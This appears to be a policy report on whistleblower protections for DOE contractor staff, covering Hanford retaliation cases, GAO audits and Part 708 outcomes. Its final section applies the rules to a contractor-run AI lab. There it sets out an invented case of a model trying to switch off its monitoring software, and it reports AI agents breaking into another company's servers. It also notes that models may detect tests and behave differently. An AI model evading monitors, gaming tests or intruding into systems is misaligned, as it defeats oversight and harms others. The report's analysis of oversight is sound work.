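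Two months later, DOE's safety office published a second assessment, *Independent Oversight Assessment, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (Department of Energy, 2012), which found significant concerns among both federal and contractor employees. The Department of Energy (2012) accepted the findings in February, so it had moved much closer to the Safety Board's view in about eight months.

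DOE and Bechtel responded with training, surveys, new oversight panels and more routes for reporting concerns. By June 2011 about 1,600 people at the plant had already received training on raising issues. DOE later made its other defence nuclear sites assess themselves.

In 2014, a follow-up assessment reported by Weapons Complex Monitor found that staff still felt unable to challenge management decisions openly. Later that year, a Hanford official said that changing the culture would probably take another couple of years.

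The Safety Board closed the recommendation on 30 July 2019 after concluding that DOE had "adequately addressed the underlying causes". DOE's list of the correspondence, *Recommendation 2011-1, Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, has no entries between July 2015 and the closure, so it is hard to tell what had changed since 2014, when employees were still reporting the original problem.

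### Donna Busche's dismissal

Donna Busche managed environmental and nuclear safety at the plant for URS. Government Executive's *Whistleblower at Hanford Nuclear Site Settles for $4.1M* (2015) reports that she and Tamosaitis had questioned the company's approach to the waste. She testified at the October 2010 hearing and appears to be the specialist DOE managers rebuked.

Busche complained to the Labor Department in 2011 and sued URS and Bechtel in federal court in 2013 under Section 211, as Tamosaitis had. URS fired her in February 2014, while the lawsuit was under way. The company said it fired her for her conduct and denied retaliating.

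An employer can dismiss someone who is suing it, but the timing would have helped Busche show that her complaints contributed to the decision. URS would then have needed strong evidence of misconduct, preferably from before she complained. It is unclear how her own retaliation claim ended, so her case is less useful than Tamosaitis's for judging whether Section 211 works.

### A millwright's layoff

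Walter Ford, a Bechtel millwright who installed machinery at the plant, lost his job in November 2011. Bechtel was laying people off because it had stopped building parts of the plant over technical concerns. Nearly four years later, Labor Department investigators found that his whistleblowing had contributed to his selection for layoff and that managers had treated him more harshly than other employees.

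The investigators ordered Bechtel to pay him $25,000 plus back pay of $4,588.50 a month until March 2012, minus anything he had earned elsewhere. The back pay would come to about $20,000 before that deduction. ExchangeMonitor reported that they did not order his reinstatement, because he would have lost his job in a later round of layoffs anyway.

Bechtel disagreed and could ask for a hearing before a judge. It is unclear whether Bechtel asked for one, or whether Ford was ever paid. Even if he was, few millwrights could afford to wait four years for about $45,000, and few lawyers would take such a case for a share of the award.

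### The pipefitters' case under state law

The longest of these disputes began in 1997, when pipefitters working for a Fluor company at Hanford refused to install a valve because they believed its pressure rating was too low for a test the company was planning. Fluor later laid off several of them, along with colleagues who had supported them. The company said it made the layoffs for ordinary business reasons.

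Eleven pipefitters sued in state court for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. This claim, which comes from court decisions rather than a statute, lets employees recover damages if an employer fires them for a reason that undermines an important public interest. A jury awarded them about $4.8 million in 2005, and the Washington Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Brundridge v. Fluor Federal Services* in 2008, 11 years after the dispute began.

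The pipefitters could sue under state law because the US Supreme Court had held in *English v. General Electric* (1990) that Section 211 does not prevent nuclear workers from bringing state claims. In state court they could have a jury trial, at a time when Section 211 did not yet let employees move a delayed case to federal court.

In *Korslund v. DynCorp* (2005), the Washington Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by other Hanford employees because it thought Section 211 already protected the public interest well enough. The court abandoned that approach in 2015, in a case about a truck driver, so Hanford employees should now find the state claim easier to bring. The state claim may be particularly useful to someone who has missed the 180-day deadline under Section 211.

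### The False Claims Act settlement

In 2013, Tamosaitis and Busche also sued Bechtel and URS under the False Claims Act, together with Gary Brunson, a former DOE engineering manager on the project. The act lets private individuals sue a company on the government's behalf for cheating it and keep part of any money recovered.

The government alleged that the companies had charged DOE for materials, services and testing that did not meet the quality standards for nuclear work. It also alleged that Bechtel had used federal money to lobby Congress for more funding for the plant. In November 2016, Bechtel agreed to pay $67.5 million and URS agreed to pay $57.5 million, for a total of $125 million. The companies did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the allegations.

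The three whistleblowers were entitled to 15 to 30 percent, depending partly on whether the government had taken over the case. They would have received between $18.75 million and $37.5 million in total, far more than Tamosaitis's own settlement. The case took less than four years.

Few employees can use this route, because they need evidence that the contractor made false claims for payment. An engineer who thinks a mixer will fail has a safety concern, but has a fraud case only if the contractor, for example, knowingly billed DOE for tests it had not done properly. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who try to stop such fraud, but the large payments come from the fraud claim.

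### Whether anyone fixed the hazards

The mixing problem remained unsolved after Bechtel declared it closed. In December 2010, less than six months later, the Safety Board issued a separate recommendation for large-scale tests of the pulse jet mixers. In 2012 DOE halted construction of the pretreatment building because of mixing and other unresolved technical problems.

Tamosaitis deserves only part of the credit. Outside engineers had found the flaw in the tests before he objected, and the Safety Board had its own experts. But he was right that the problem needed more work than the June 2010 deadline allowed, and even the extra three months he wanted would have been far too short.

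DOE later tested a full-size tank with a new mixing design. It also found a way to start treating waste without the pretreatment building. Equipment near the tanks filters out solids and removes radioactive caesium from some of the liquid, which can then go directly to the part of the plant that handles less radioactive waste. This avoids the mixing problem for that liquid but not for the sludge.

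In 2019 DOE expected the plant to start treating the less radioactive waste by 2023. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) described one of the last tests before the plant received real waste. That waste arrived in September 2025, and the plant began making glass from it the following month. The plant still cannot treat the most radioactive waste, which DOE planned in 2019 to start treating by 2036.

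DOE now plans to send that waste to the glass plant without using the original pretreatment building either. It also wants to set some of the less radioactive waste in grout, a cement-like material. In August 2026, DOE and its contractors held a public meeting on permit changes for this "glass plus grout" plan, according to its *Event Calendar*. Washington State expects the cleanup to last until 2086 even if Congress provides enough money.

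The other two technical concerns got a quicker response. DOE's safety office studied the airborne particles and concluded that it should use a more cautious standard figure. Work on some tanks stopped as soon as the project had read the plutonium report. In both cases, the information had existed for months before anyone with the power to act on it did.

### Hanford since 2020

Whistleblowers at the plant have continued to expose fraud. In September 2020 Bechtel and AECOM agreed to pay $57.75 million in another False Claims Act case, over allegations that they had billed DOE for hours when construction workers had nothing to do.

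No retaliation case from Hanford since 2020 seems to have led to a published ruling or settlement comparable to Tamosaitis's. Retaliation may have become less common after the attention to the plant's safety culture, but it is too early to be confident that it has, because contractors often settle privately and the cases from 2010 and 2011 took years to become widely known.

Recent disputes have been more about workers who became ill. A 2018 Washington law requires officials to presume that work at Hanford caused certain cancers and lung diseases. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) reports that DOE has nevertheless spent nearly $12 million contesting claims. DOE has not recommended approving any of the 102 claims workers have filed since 2023. It has appealed more than 20 times in the case of Lonnie Rouse, who worked at Hanford for nearly 20 years and now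 needs round-the-clock care.

DOE may have good medical grounds for contesting some compensation claims, and contesting a claim is not retaliation. But these workers might have avoided some of their illnesses if someone had reported the exposure early and managers had acted on it. Employees who see DOE contest sick colleagues' claims may doubt that it will be more generous to someone who reports a hazard before anybody is hurt.

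## What audits and complaint records show

The Hanford cases became well known because they led to lawsuits and large settlements, so they are a poor guide to how most contractor employees fare. The most thorough attempt to find out is the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Energy Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016). GAO concluded that DOE had no reliable way to judge whether contractor staff felt free to raise concerns. Since DOE revised Part 708 in 2019, employees have won one of the eight complaints that OHA is known to have decided, but it is hard to draw conclusions from so few cases.

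### How GAO carried out the audit

Senators Edward Markey, Claire McCaskill and Ron Wyden asked GAO for the audit in March 2014. They were worried about retaliation at Hanford, but GAO widened it to other sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators decry Energy Department ‘war on whistleblowers’*.

GAO visited Hanford, Los Alamos and Savannah River, each with a budget of about $2 billion, and interviewed staff from ten contractors there. It read the files of 87 Part 708 complaints that employees at ten sites filed between fiscal years 2009 and 2014. It also examined the surveys that DOE and its contractors used to check whether staff felt able to speak up.

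The ten sites had the largest budgets among those with at least one recent Part 708 complaint. This excluded any large site with no recent complaints, which may have been well managed or may have had employees who were afraid to complain. GAO warned that its findings from the complaint files did not necessarily apply to all DOE sites.

### Measuring a chilled work environment

After the Safety Board criticised Hanford's glass plant in 2011, DOE checked whether other sites had the same problem. Its independent oversight office assessed four construction projects and the whole Pantex weapons plant in 2012 and 2013. DOE offices and contractors at 12 sites then assessed themselves.

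GAO thought the independent assessments were generally sound. Outside experts ran the surveys and asked everyone the same questions. Response rates were between 81 and 92 percent in three of the surveys and were 62 and 68 percent in the other two. One question asked whether staff agreed that "management does not tolerate retaliation of any kind for raising concerns".

| Project or site | Contractor staff who agreed |
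|---|---|
| Sodium Bearing Waste Treatment Project, Idaho | 60 percent |
| Salt Waste Processing Facility, Savannah River | 60 percent |
| Pantex Plant, Texas | 65 percent |
| Uranium Processing Facility, Y-12, Tennessee | 70 percent |
| Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement Project, Los Alamos | 65 to 78 percent, depending on the contractor |

The Center for Public Integrity reported that roughly a third of employees at four of the sites "disputed" the statement. That word is probably too strong, because people who did not agree may have been neutral or unsure. But an employee who is unsure whether managers will retaliate may also keep quiet.

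The self-assessments were much less reliable. DOE's oversight office reported in February 2014 that people with little survey experience had written many of the questionnaires. Some questions were leading, and others asked about two things at once. Some staff had to log in through a screen warning that their activity might be monitored. One organisation thought a 25 percent response rate was good.

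GAO found other contractor and DOE surveys with response rates of 19 percent and about 5 percent. At a contractor with 1,000 employees, a 5 percent response rate would mean 50 responses. If 45 of those respondents felt safe, the contractor could report that 90 percent of respondents did, but the 950 employees who did not answer may include everyone who was too afraid to respond.

Fear seems to have kept some employees from answering a survey at Savannah River, where 18 of 97 responded. Responses fell off within hours of the launch, after one employee asked whether the electronic folder holding the completed forms would protect anonymity.

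DOE abandoned its first attempt at a 2012 survey at Hanford because someone discovered that answers could be linked to individuals. A contractor employee who helped design the survey heard that managers had pressed staff for favourable answers in the second attempt. DOE's consultant then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect anonymity, and left a summary that DOE officials did not find very useful.

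DOE had also not decided what counted as a good survey result. The contractor building Hanford's glass plant drew positive conclusions when 63 to 74 percent of its staff said they could raise concerns without fear. DOE's reviewers got 72 to 80 percent on a similar question in 2014 and rated the plant "in need of attention". The following year they accidentally reversed the wording of the question, which made it hard to tell whether anything had changed.

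In its February 2014 report, the oversight office advised caution in drawing conclusions from the self-assessments. Three months later, DOE's summary of the whole exercise left out that advice and said the self-assessments had provided "valuable insights".

### Why employees distrusted the official channels

DOE and many of its contractors run employee concerns programmes, which let staff report a problem to someone other than their managers. Some contractors had put theirs in the human resources or legal department. Those departments also handle layoffs and defend the company against retaliation claims, so employees had good reason to be wary of reporting problems there.

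DOE's own programme sometimes passed concerns back to the contractor, although it was meant to be the independent alternative. At one site, DOE transferred 14 percent of concerns to contractor organisations and referred another 26 percent to them. DOE's guidance did not require its staff to ask the employee first, or to tell them.

At another site, a contractor used the Freedom of Information Act to get records of an employee's dealings with DOE's programme. It then warned staff at a meeting not to take concerns there, and the number of reports from them dropped substantially. The DOE official who ran the programme told GAO he would not use it himself.

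In a third case, a small subcontractor complained to DOE in October 2015 about unrealistic construction deadlines. A federal investigator agreed that the deadline pressure was a safety problem and wrote to the main contractor. The subcontractor lost its contract the day after the letter arrived.

These accounts are worrying, but GAO did not test them as a court would. Every DOE programme manager whom GAO asked knew of contractors with a chilled work environment, though these managers' job is to handle complaints, so they are likely to see more problems than most people. At the site where the subcontractor lost its contract, a DOE contracting officer had seen no evidence of a chilled environment, but a contractor official had seen it in "certain pockets".

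### Sandra Black's dismissal

Sandra Black started at the Savannah River Site as a secretary in 1980. By 2009 she was running the employee concerns programme of Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the site's operating contractor. Her January 2014 appraisal said her integrity was "without question", and that September the company gave her a $2,500 award.

On 27 October 2014, she met GAO's auditors. Her supervisor had told her she could say whatever she wanted. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Retaliation Investigation* (2017), Black said she described four cases in which the company had interfered with her work:

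- The company's deputy general counsel told her and her assistant to change findings that supported an employee who had alleged retaliation.
- Two vice presidents refused to act when her office confirmed that nuclear safety staff were afraid to report problems. One of them named the staff in a written rebuttal.
- An executive seemed more interested in who had reported improperly stored chemicals than in solving the problem, and called that person a "rat".
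- The deputy general counsel pressed her to close a case about unpaid lunch breaks before the company had resolved it.

Three weeks after the meeting, Black's supervisor told her she would move to a new post with no job description. Black protested to the company's president, Carol Johnson, and mentioned what she had told GAO. In early December, Johnson said Black could keep her job and report directly to her.

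On 8 December, the company completed the paperwork to dismiss Black, but Johnson delayed the dismissal until after Christmas. On 16 December, the company announced that Black would report to Johnson. It dismissed her on 7 January 2015 for "unsatisfactory job performance".

The company denied that the dismissal had anything to do with GAO. Managers told the Inspector General that Black was slow to resolve cases and got on badly with senior colleagues. Johnson said Black had been belligerent and used profanity when they discussed the transfer. She also thought it disrespectful that Black made senior managers sign confidentiality agreements before telling them who had complained.

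This may have been partly true, since Black's former supervisor also said that her appraisals had not fully reflected the strained relationships. But the company had no written record of any criticism. Johnson said she had considered Black's past appraisals but did not know about the recent award. She also said the company's policy of giving warnings before dismissal applied mainly to non-managers, but the Inspector General found no such limit in the policy.

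Black had trouble getting her case heard. Her lawyer sent DOE a Part 708 complaint on the last permitted day, and Black then also filed with the Labor Department. OHA dismissed the Part 708 complaint because employees cannot pursue two remedies at once. Black argued that the Labor Department could not consider some of her disclosures, including those to GAO. The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Sandra Black* (2015) rejected this argument because both complaints concerned her firing.

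She succeeded under Section 4712, which specifically protects reports to GAO. DOE had added the necessary clause to her employer's contract in October 2014, the same month she met the auditors. None of the five Hanford contractors in GAO's audit had accepted the clause by 2016, so an employee of theirs in her position could not have used Section 4712.

The Inspector General found in January 2017 that the company had failed to justify the dismissal, and OHA ruled for Black the following month. The Associated Press (2017) reported that DOE ordered the company to rehire her and pay nearly $372,000 in back pay, benefits and damages. She was due back in her old job on 1 April, almost 27 months after losing it. The company still denied retaliating. Later that year, DOE proposed a $320,000 fine against the company, apparently over her case.

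### What DOE did about the recommendations

DOE agreed with five of GAO's six recommendations. It rejected the proposal to evaluate Section 4712, then still a trial, on the grounds that it had no authority over its Inspector General. GAO replied that DOE itself was responsible for adding the protection to contracts. GAO now lists four recommendations as implemented:

| Recommendation | Status | What DOE did |
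|---|---|---|
| Have an independent body regularly measure whether staff feel able to raise concerns | Open, partly addressed | Assessed the quality of safety culture surveys at several sites |
| Make employee concerns programmes more independent | Implemented | Issued a new order in January 2019 and wrote a checklist for reviewing contractors' programmes |
| Evaluate the Section 4712 trial | Closed, not implemented | Reviewed Part 708, but did not assess which contractors had refused Section 4712 or why |
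| Speed up the rule on fines for retaliation over nuclear safety | Implemented | Changed the rule, with effect from January 2017 |
| Look for retaliation cases proven elsewhere | Implemented | Began checking Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter |
| Define evidence of a chilled work environment and the steps to take against contractors | Implemented | Revised its safety policy in January 2018 |

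The last of these looks weaker than its status suggests. The revised policy says staff should feel free to raise concerns and lists the ways DOE can hold contractors accountable, most of which DOE already had. GAO's summary does not mention a new definition of evidence, though the lack of one was a large part of the original problem. A contracting officer who sees that 35 percent of staff do not trust management may still not know whether that is bad enough to justify a penalty.

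DOE has made slower progress on independent measurement. In fiscal years 2024 and 2025, its oversight office examined how well several sites designed and interpreted their safety culture surveys. Earlier reviews had found significant room for improvement, so some of the problems from 2014 seem to have lasted about a decade. DOE planned to publish the lessons in 2026, and GAO says doing so may fully address its recommendation. Better surveys would help, but contractors that run their own would still have an interest in the results.

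### How complaints end

GAO did not report how many of the 87 complaints succeeded, failed or settled. It described several that failed, mostly to show how hard the process is for someone without a lawyer.

In one case, an investigator dismissed a complaint as too vague. The employee gave more detail on appeal, but lost again because the new account did not match her earlier testimony. A lawyer would probably have put the detail in the original complaint. Other employees missed the 90-day filing deadline. The Office of Hearings and Appeals dismissed another employee's case because he refused to proceed until the Inspector General published documents that he thought would support him.

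Another employee reported that a contractor was changing classified drawings of nuclear weapons without proper approval. OHA dismissed his complaint because his allegations, even if true, did not plausibly show that he had disclosed a substantial violation, fraud or gross mismanagement. The Inspector General later confirmed that the contractor had done what the employee reported. OHA could only judge the case he presented, and its officials told GAO that a neutral tribunal cannot ignore precedent to help one side. Still, the employee seems to have lost because he argued his case badly. GAO did not compare employees who had lawyers with those who did not, so it is unclear how much a lawyer helps.

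The table counts OHA's Part 708 decisions from May 2020 to autumn 2026. The first decision listed after the 2019 revision of Part 708 took effect, on 1 October that year, is from May 2020. The counts come from OHA's current published list of whistleblower decisions and an earlier version that gives more names and dates.

| Type of decision | Granted | Denied or dismissed | Result not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
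| Initial decision on an employee's complaint | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Appeal against an OHA decision | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Appeal against a field office's dismissal | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The table leaves out Stephen Christopher's case, which OHA decided under Section 4712, and four entries that are procedural, unclear or follow-up orders. One of the four, a supplemental decision in Addam Pack's case, presumably sets out what his employer owes him.

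Pack's case is the only known employee win among the initial decisions. The seven losses include Micheal Ramirez's case and *In the Matter of Krisna Johnson* (Fine, 2022), another complaint against Savannah River Nuclear Solutions. In Johnson's case, the judge ruled for the contractor without a hearing.

Employees have done better at getting dismissed complaints reopened. OHA granted one such appeal in September 2025 and two more, probably the two with no listed result, in May and July 2026. Winning this kind of appeal lets an employee continue with the complaint, but it does not mean OHA found retaliation. In the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Michelle B. Bryant* (2018), for example, OHA partly reversed a decision that some of a Sandia employee's allegations were too old to consider.

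### Why the figures are hard to interpret

The 87 complaints in GAO's audit averaged fewer than two per site per year, although these were among DOE's largest sites. Perhaps managers usually dealt with problems fairly, or perhaps employees were afraid to complain or thought it was pointless. The number of complaints does not show which, because fear can either lower or raise it. Reports to DOE fell at the site where the contractor warned staff not to make them. At Savannah River, where one employee asked, "what do you think they will do to me?", they rose after Black's dismissal because employees no longer trusted the company's own programme.

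It would help if an outside body surveyed staff at every site anonymously each year, using the same question about whether they feel safe reporting concerns. DOE could then compare the answers with the number of concerns reported per 1,000 workers. A low rate would be reassuring at a site where nearly everyone feels safe reporting, but alarming at one where a third do not. After an accident, DOE could also ask whether anyone had known about the hazard and kept quiet.

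The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already treats retaliation complaints at the companies it regulates as a warning sign. It tracks even unproven allegations, because they can also discourage other employees from speaking up. If the commission thinks a company's staff are afraid to raise concerns, it sends the company a public letter asking how the company will address the problem.

Settlements make the success rate hard to interpret. Suppose 20 employees complain and ten have good cases. The contractors settle eight of the good cases, and the judge decides the other 12 complaints correctly. Only two of those 12 employees (17 percent) win, even though half of the original complaints were justified. OHA's list probably leaves out some settled cases. Its case numbers for 2025 go up to at least six, but only three of those cases are identifiable on the list. The others may have been settled or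 withdrawn, or may still be pending.

GAO tried to count settlements at the three sites it visited but could not confirm that its information was complete. DOE could count them more easily because contractors need its permission for settlements of $25,000 or more. Each year, DOE could publish the number of settlements, their total cost, and the stage each case had reached, without naming anyone.

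In March 2014, DOE asked its Inspector General to review the dismissal of Donna Busche, the Hanford safety manager. The Inspector General could not reach a conclusion because two contractors withheld several thousand emails and other documents. The contractors mostly claimed attorney-client privilege, although their contracts required them to hand over such material.

Even complete settlement figures would not show whether the remaining employees lost because of weak claims or a weak process. Ramirez's claim was weak, but the case about the weapons drawings suggests a weak process. DOE could find out which is more common by asking outside lawyers to review a sample of rejected complaints without knowing the result. It could also record how often the underlying safety concern turned out to be right, and whether similar complaints do better when a lawyer writes them. In 2016, OHA tracked how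 quickly it handled cases and how well it wrote its decisions, but it had not assessed whether Part 708 protected employees effectively.

DOE's Inspector General opened 45 investigations into alleged retaliation in fiscal year 2025, up from five the year before, according to the NOTUS news report *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. Retaliation may have become more common, but more employees may also have heard of Section 4712, or the Inspector General may have started accepting cases it would once have turned away. The total may also include federal employees, thousands of whom left DOE that year. The figure would be much more informative if the Inspector General published how many of the 45 cases came from contractor employees and how many it eventually upheld, though some of those results would not arrive until the 2030s if the cases take as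 long as Christopher's.

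## How these rules would apply to researchers at a contractor-run AI lab

The US government does not own a frontier AI lab (one that builds the most capable models). If it acquired one and hired a company or university to run it, the researchers would be in much the same legal position as staff at Hanford or Los Alamos. A researcher who reported false test results to the right official would have good protection, but one who refused to train a model, or who warned of a catastrophe that might be years away, would have much less.

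### Proposals for a government AI lab

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The original project relied on contractors such as DuPont, which built and ran Hanford's reactors, and the University of California, which ran Los Alamos.

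*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the government could run a single national AGI project safely, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Hastings-Woodhouse expected both federal employees and contractors to work on it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a smaller contractor-run lab for the Department of Commerce, which would test AI models and help set standards. One reason for using a contractor is pay, since new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers can earn five times the cap or more.

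*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into something like national laboratories if they fail financially. But it also describes the nationalized companies as government agencies with civil-service pay. If the researchers became federal employees, the Whistleblower Protection Act would cover them and they would not need the contractor rules.

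The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces growing public interest in state control of AI labs to an early 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over military uses of AI.

### What DOE and AI companies already do together

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Researchers at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories would also be able to use it.

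DOE has since started the Genesis Mission, a programme to build a national AI platform for science. The journalist Lindsey Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) that 11 partners had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google also contributed. The programme has 297 projects in its first year, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

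This work does not turn the AI companies into operating contractors. A Los Alamos scientist who uses OpenAI's model works for the laboratory's contractor and already has rights under Part 708. An OpenAI engineer whose company only donates computing credits probably does not have those rights, because Part 708 defines a contractor as a seller of goods or services. If DOE paid OpenAI to maintain the model on Venado, the engineers who did that work would probably be covered.

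### Three ways to set up the lab

A researcher's rights would depend on who owned the building, which agency signed the contract, and what the work was for.

| Arrangement | Part 708 | Section 211 | Law enforced through an Inspector General |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE-owned or DOE-leased site | Applies | Applies only if DOE indemnifies the contractor, and only to concerns under nuclear law | Section 4712 |
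| Company's own premises, under a DOE contract | Applies only if the work relates directly to a DOE site | Applies only if DOE indemnifies the contractor, and only to concerns under nuclear law | Section 4712 |
| Defense Department contract | Does not apply | Does not normally apply | 10 U.S.C. 4701 |

An AI lab that was part of Los Alamos would probably share the operating contractor's indemnity for nuclear accidents. A new AI centre on empty DOE land, with no nuclear material, might have no indemnity. Without indemnity, its staff would have no claim under Section 211, and DOE could not fine the contractor for retaliation.

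Working for DOE from its own offices would not by itself exempt an AI company from Part 708. In the 1990s, when the rule covered only work performed at a DOE site, a contractor called META dismissed Lawrence Cornett, who had been working on an environmental study of DOE's waste programme. META argued that Part 708 did not apply because, it said, it had done almost all of the substantive work at its own premises in Gaithersburg, Maryland. DOE's tribunal rejected the argument, and the deputy secretary agreed with the tribunal. DOE dropped the site requirement in 1999.

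The work must still relate directly to a DOE site. If the company trained its models on a DOE supercomputer, its researchers would probably qualify wherever they worked. If the company used its own data centre and sent DOE the finished model, it could argue that the work did not relate directly to a DOE site. DOE could largely settle the question by leasing the data centre.

Government control alone would not be enough to bring a lab's researchers under Part 708. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its contracts, though lawyers disagree about how far that power goes. If DOE directed a lab this way without owning or leasing it, the researchers might not be covered. DOE's worker safety rule, Part 851, is broader because it also covers places that DOE controls, as the department noted in a reply to the contractor Parsons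 about its offices near the Savannah River Site.

### A lab run for the Defense Department

A researcher whom a DOE contractor assigns to another agency may lose Part 708's protections. Paul Cole held a fellowship managed by Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a DOE contractor, but worked in Hawaii for the Defense Department office that accounted for missing service members. In the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Dr. Paul M. Cole, Ph.D* (2014), OHA refused to consider his complaint because his work concerned the Defense Department's activities.

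DOE's field office similarly dismissed a complaint from a worker at NASA's Plum Brook facility because DOE neither owned nor leased the facility. Argonne National Laboratory, a DOE site, was overseeing work there under an agreement between the two agencies. The worker appealed, but it is unclear who won. These cases could matter to AI researchers because the Genesis Mission now involves more than a dozen agencies.

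Researchers at a Defense Department lab would instead use 10 U.S.C. 4701, which closely resembles Section 4712. They would send their complaints to the Defense Department's Inspector General, but the deadlines are the same. The statute covers violations of law in competing for a contract as well as in carrying it out, so a researcher could report that a company had faked a model's test scores to win the work.

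Like Section 4712, the statute excludes intelligence agencies. These include the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department and would be an obvious sponsor for a secret AI project.

### An invented case of missing test results

Suppose a university runs an AI lab for DOE in a DOE-owned building. Before each large training run for a new model, the lab must send DOE a safety report. A researcher discovers that the lab ran 12 tests to see whether its latest model would try to switch off the software that monitors it. The model tried to in three of them. The report to DOE lists only the other nine and states that the model passed every test.

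On 2 March the researcher emails her manager about the missing tests. She tells the DOE official in charge of the programme on 9 March, an independent evaluator on 16 March and a journalist on 23 March. On 30 March her manager orders her to start the next training run, and she refuses. The lab dismisses her on 6 April. None of the information is classified.

| What she did | Part 708 | Section 4712 | Section 211 |
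|---|---|---|---|
| Told her manager | Protected | Protected if the manager is responsible for dealing with misconduct | Not protected |
| Told the DOE official | Protected | Protected if the official oversees or manages the contract | Not protected |
| Told the evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Told the journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Refused to start the run | Probably not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

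At a Defense Department lab, the results under 10 U.S.C. 4701 would be the same as those in the Section 4712 column if the researcher told a Defense Department official who oversaw the contract.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act does not help because it covers only matters under two nuclear laws. That might change if the missing tests showed that the model could reveal secret nuclear weapons designs, because one of those laws, the Atomic Energy Act, restricts that information. It might also change if the lab planned to let the model control equipment at a nuclear plant.

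### Telling the manager and DOE

The researcher does not have to show the model is dangerous, because hiding failed tests from DOE could itself break the federal law against false statements to the government, and could be fraud if the lab did it to get paid. The omission also looks substantial, since DOE would rely on the report when deciding whether the next run was safe. Omitting a duplicate of a test the report already described would probably be too minor.

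Stephen Christopher won his case over the destruction of records at a nuclear waste site without having to show that anyone was in danger. The AI researcher could argue her case the same way, as one about what the contractor told the government.

The lab might reply that it left out the three tests because they were faulty, which could be true. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that AI models can sometimes detect tests and may behave differently as a result. Researchers can therefore disagree in good faith about what a test showed, and OHA rejected James Doyle's Los Alamos complaint partly because it rested on a "debatable assertion".

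The researcher should therefore concentrate on what the report left out. Anyone can check whether it mentions 12 tests or nine, while experts might argue for months about whether the model would escape its monitoring. If an appendix explained why the lab had rejected three tests, and she had not read it, her belief might not be reasonable.

A researcher's email to her manager is enough under Part 708, which protects reports to the employer. For Section 4712, she would be safer copying the lab's compliance office, because a research manager may not be responsible for investigating misconduct.

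She also has to choose the right federal official. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has expertise in evaluating AI models and might understand the failed tests better than DOE's staff. But a report to the center would probably not be protected under either law unless the center's staff had an official role in overseeing the lab or managing the contract.

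### Telling an outside evaluator or a journalist

OpenAI had a dispute over contact with evaluators in 2026. In July it revealed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. It let two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. In October it fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for that investigation.

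Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A colleague, Mikita Balesni, said managers had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing company secrets. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email, which her job had once required.

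OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment, so it is hard to tell which account is right.

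If the same dispute arose at a contractor-run lab, neither Part 708 nor Section 4712 would protect the conversations with METR. An evaluator is not a federal official or the researcher's employer, and hiring it to test the model would not change that. Part 708 does forbid retaliation for a report made by someone else at an employee's request, so the researcher in the invented case could ask the evaluator to pass her concern to DOE. But the lab could still say it had dismissed her for giving confidential material to an outsider.

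A lab's confidentiality policy cannot take away a researcher's right under Section 4712 to report to the people listed in that section, and the Defense Department's statute has the same rule. The policy can still forbid the researcher to speak to anyone else.

Neither law protects her report to the journalist, although a federal employee who told a newspaper about the missing tests might have a claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public employees generally have stronger whistleblower protection than private ones. If the government hired a contractor, the lab could pay more, but its researchers would lose some of their freedom to speak publicly.

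### Refusing to start the training run

Part 708 protects an employee who refuses to do work only if the work would break a federal health or safety law or the employee reasonably fears serious injury. No federal health or safety law appears to limit the training of AI models. A 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government but did not specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

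The researcher would therefore have to show a substantial risk that the training run would seriously hurt someone. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control during training. Three failed tests of an earlier model would be some evidence of this, but an OHA judge would probably want a clearer account of who might be injured and how.

A researcher's refusal would be easier to defend if the model controlled physical equipment. DOE and the National Science Foundation are investing in autonomous laboratories, according to Wilkinson. Suppose a model in such a laboratory has twice ignored a limit on heating a flammable solvent, and a manager tells a researcher to run the experiment again with people in the room. The researcher can identify the likely accident and who it would hurt, as an electrician can when told to work on a live panel.

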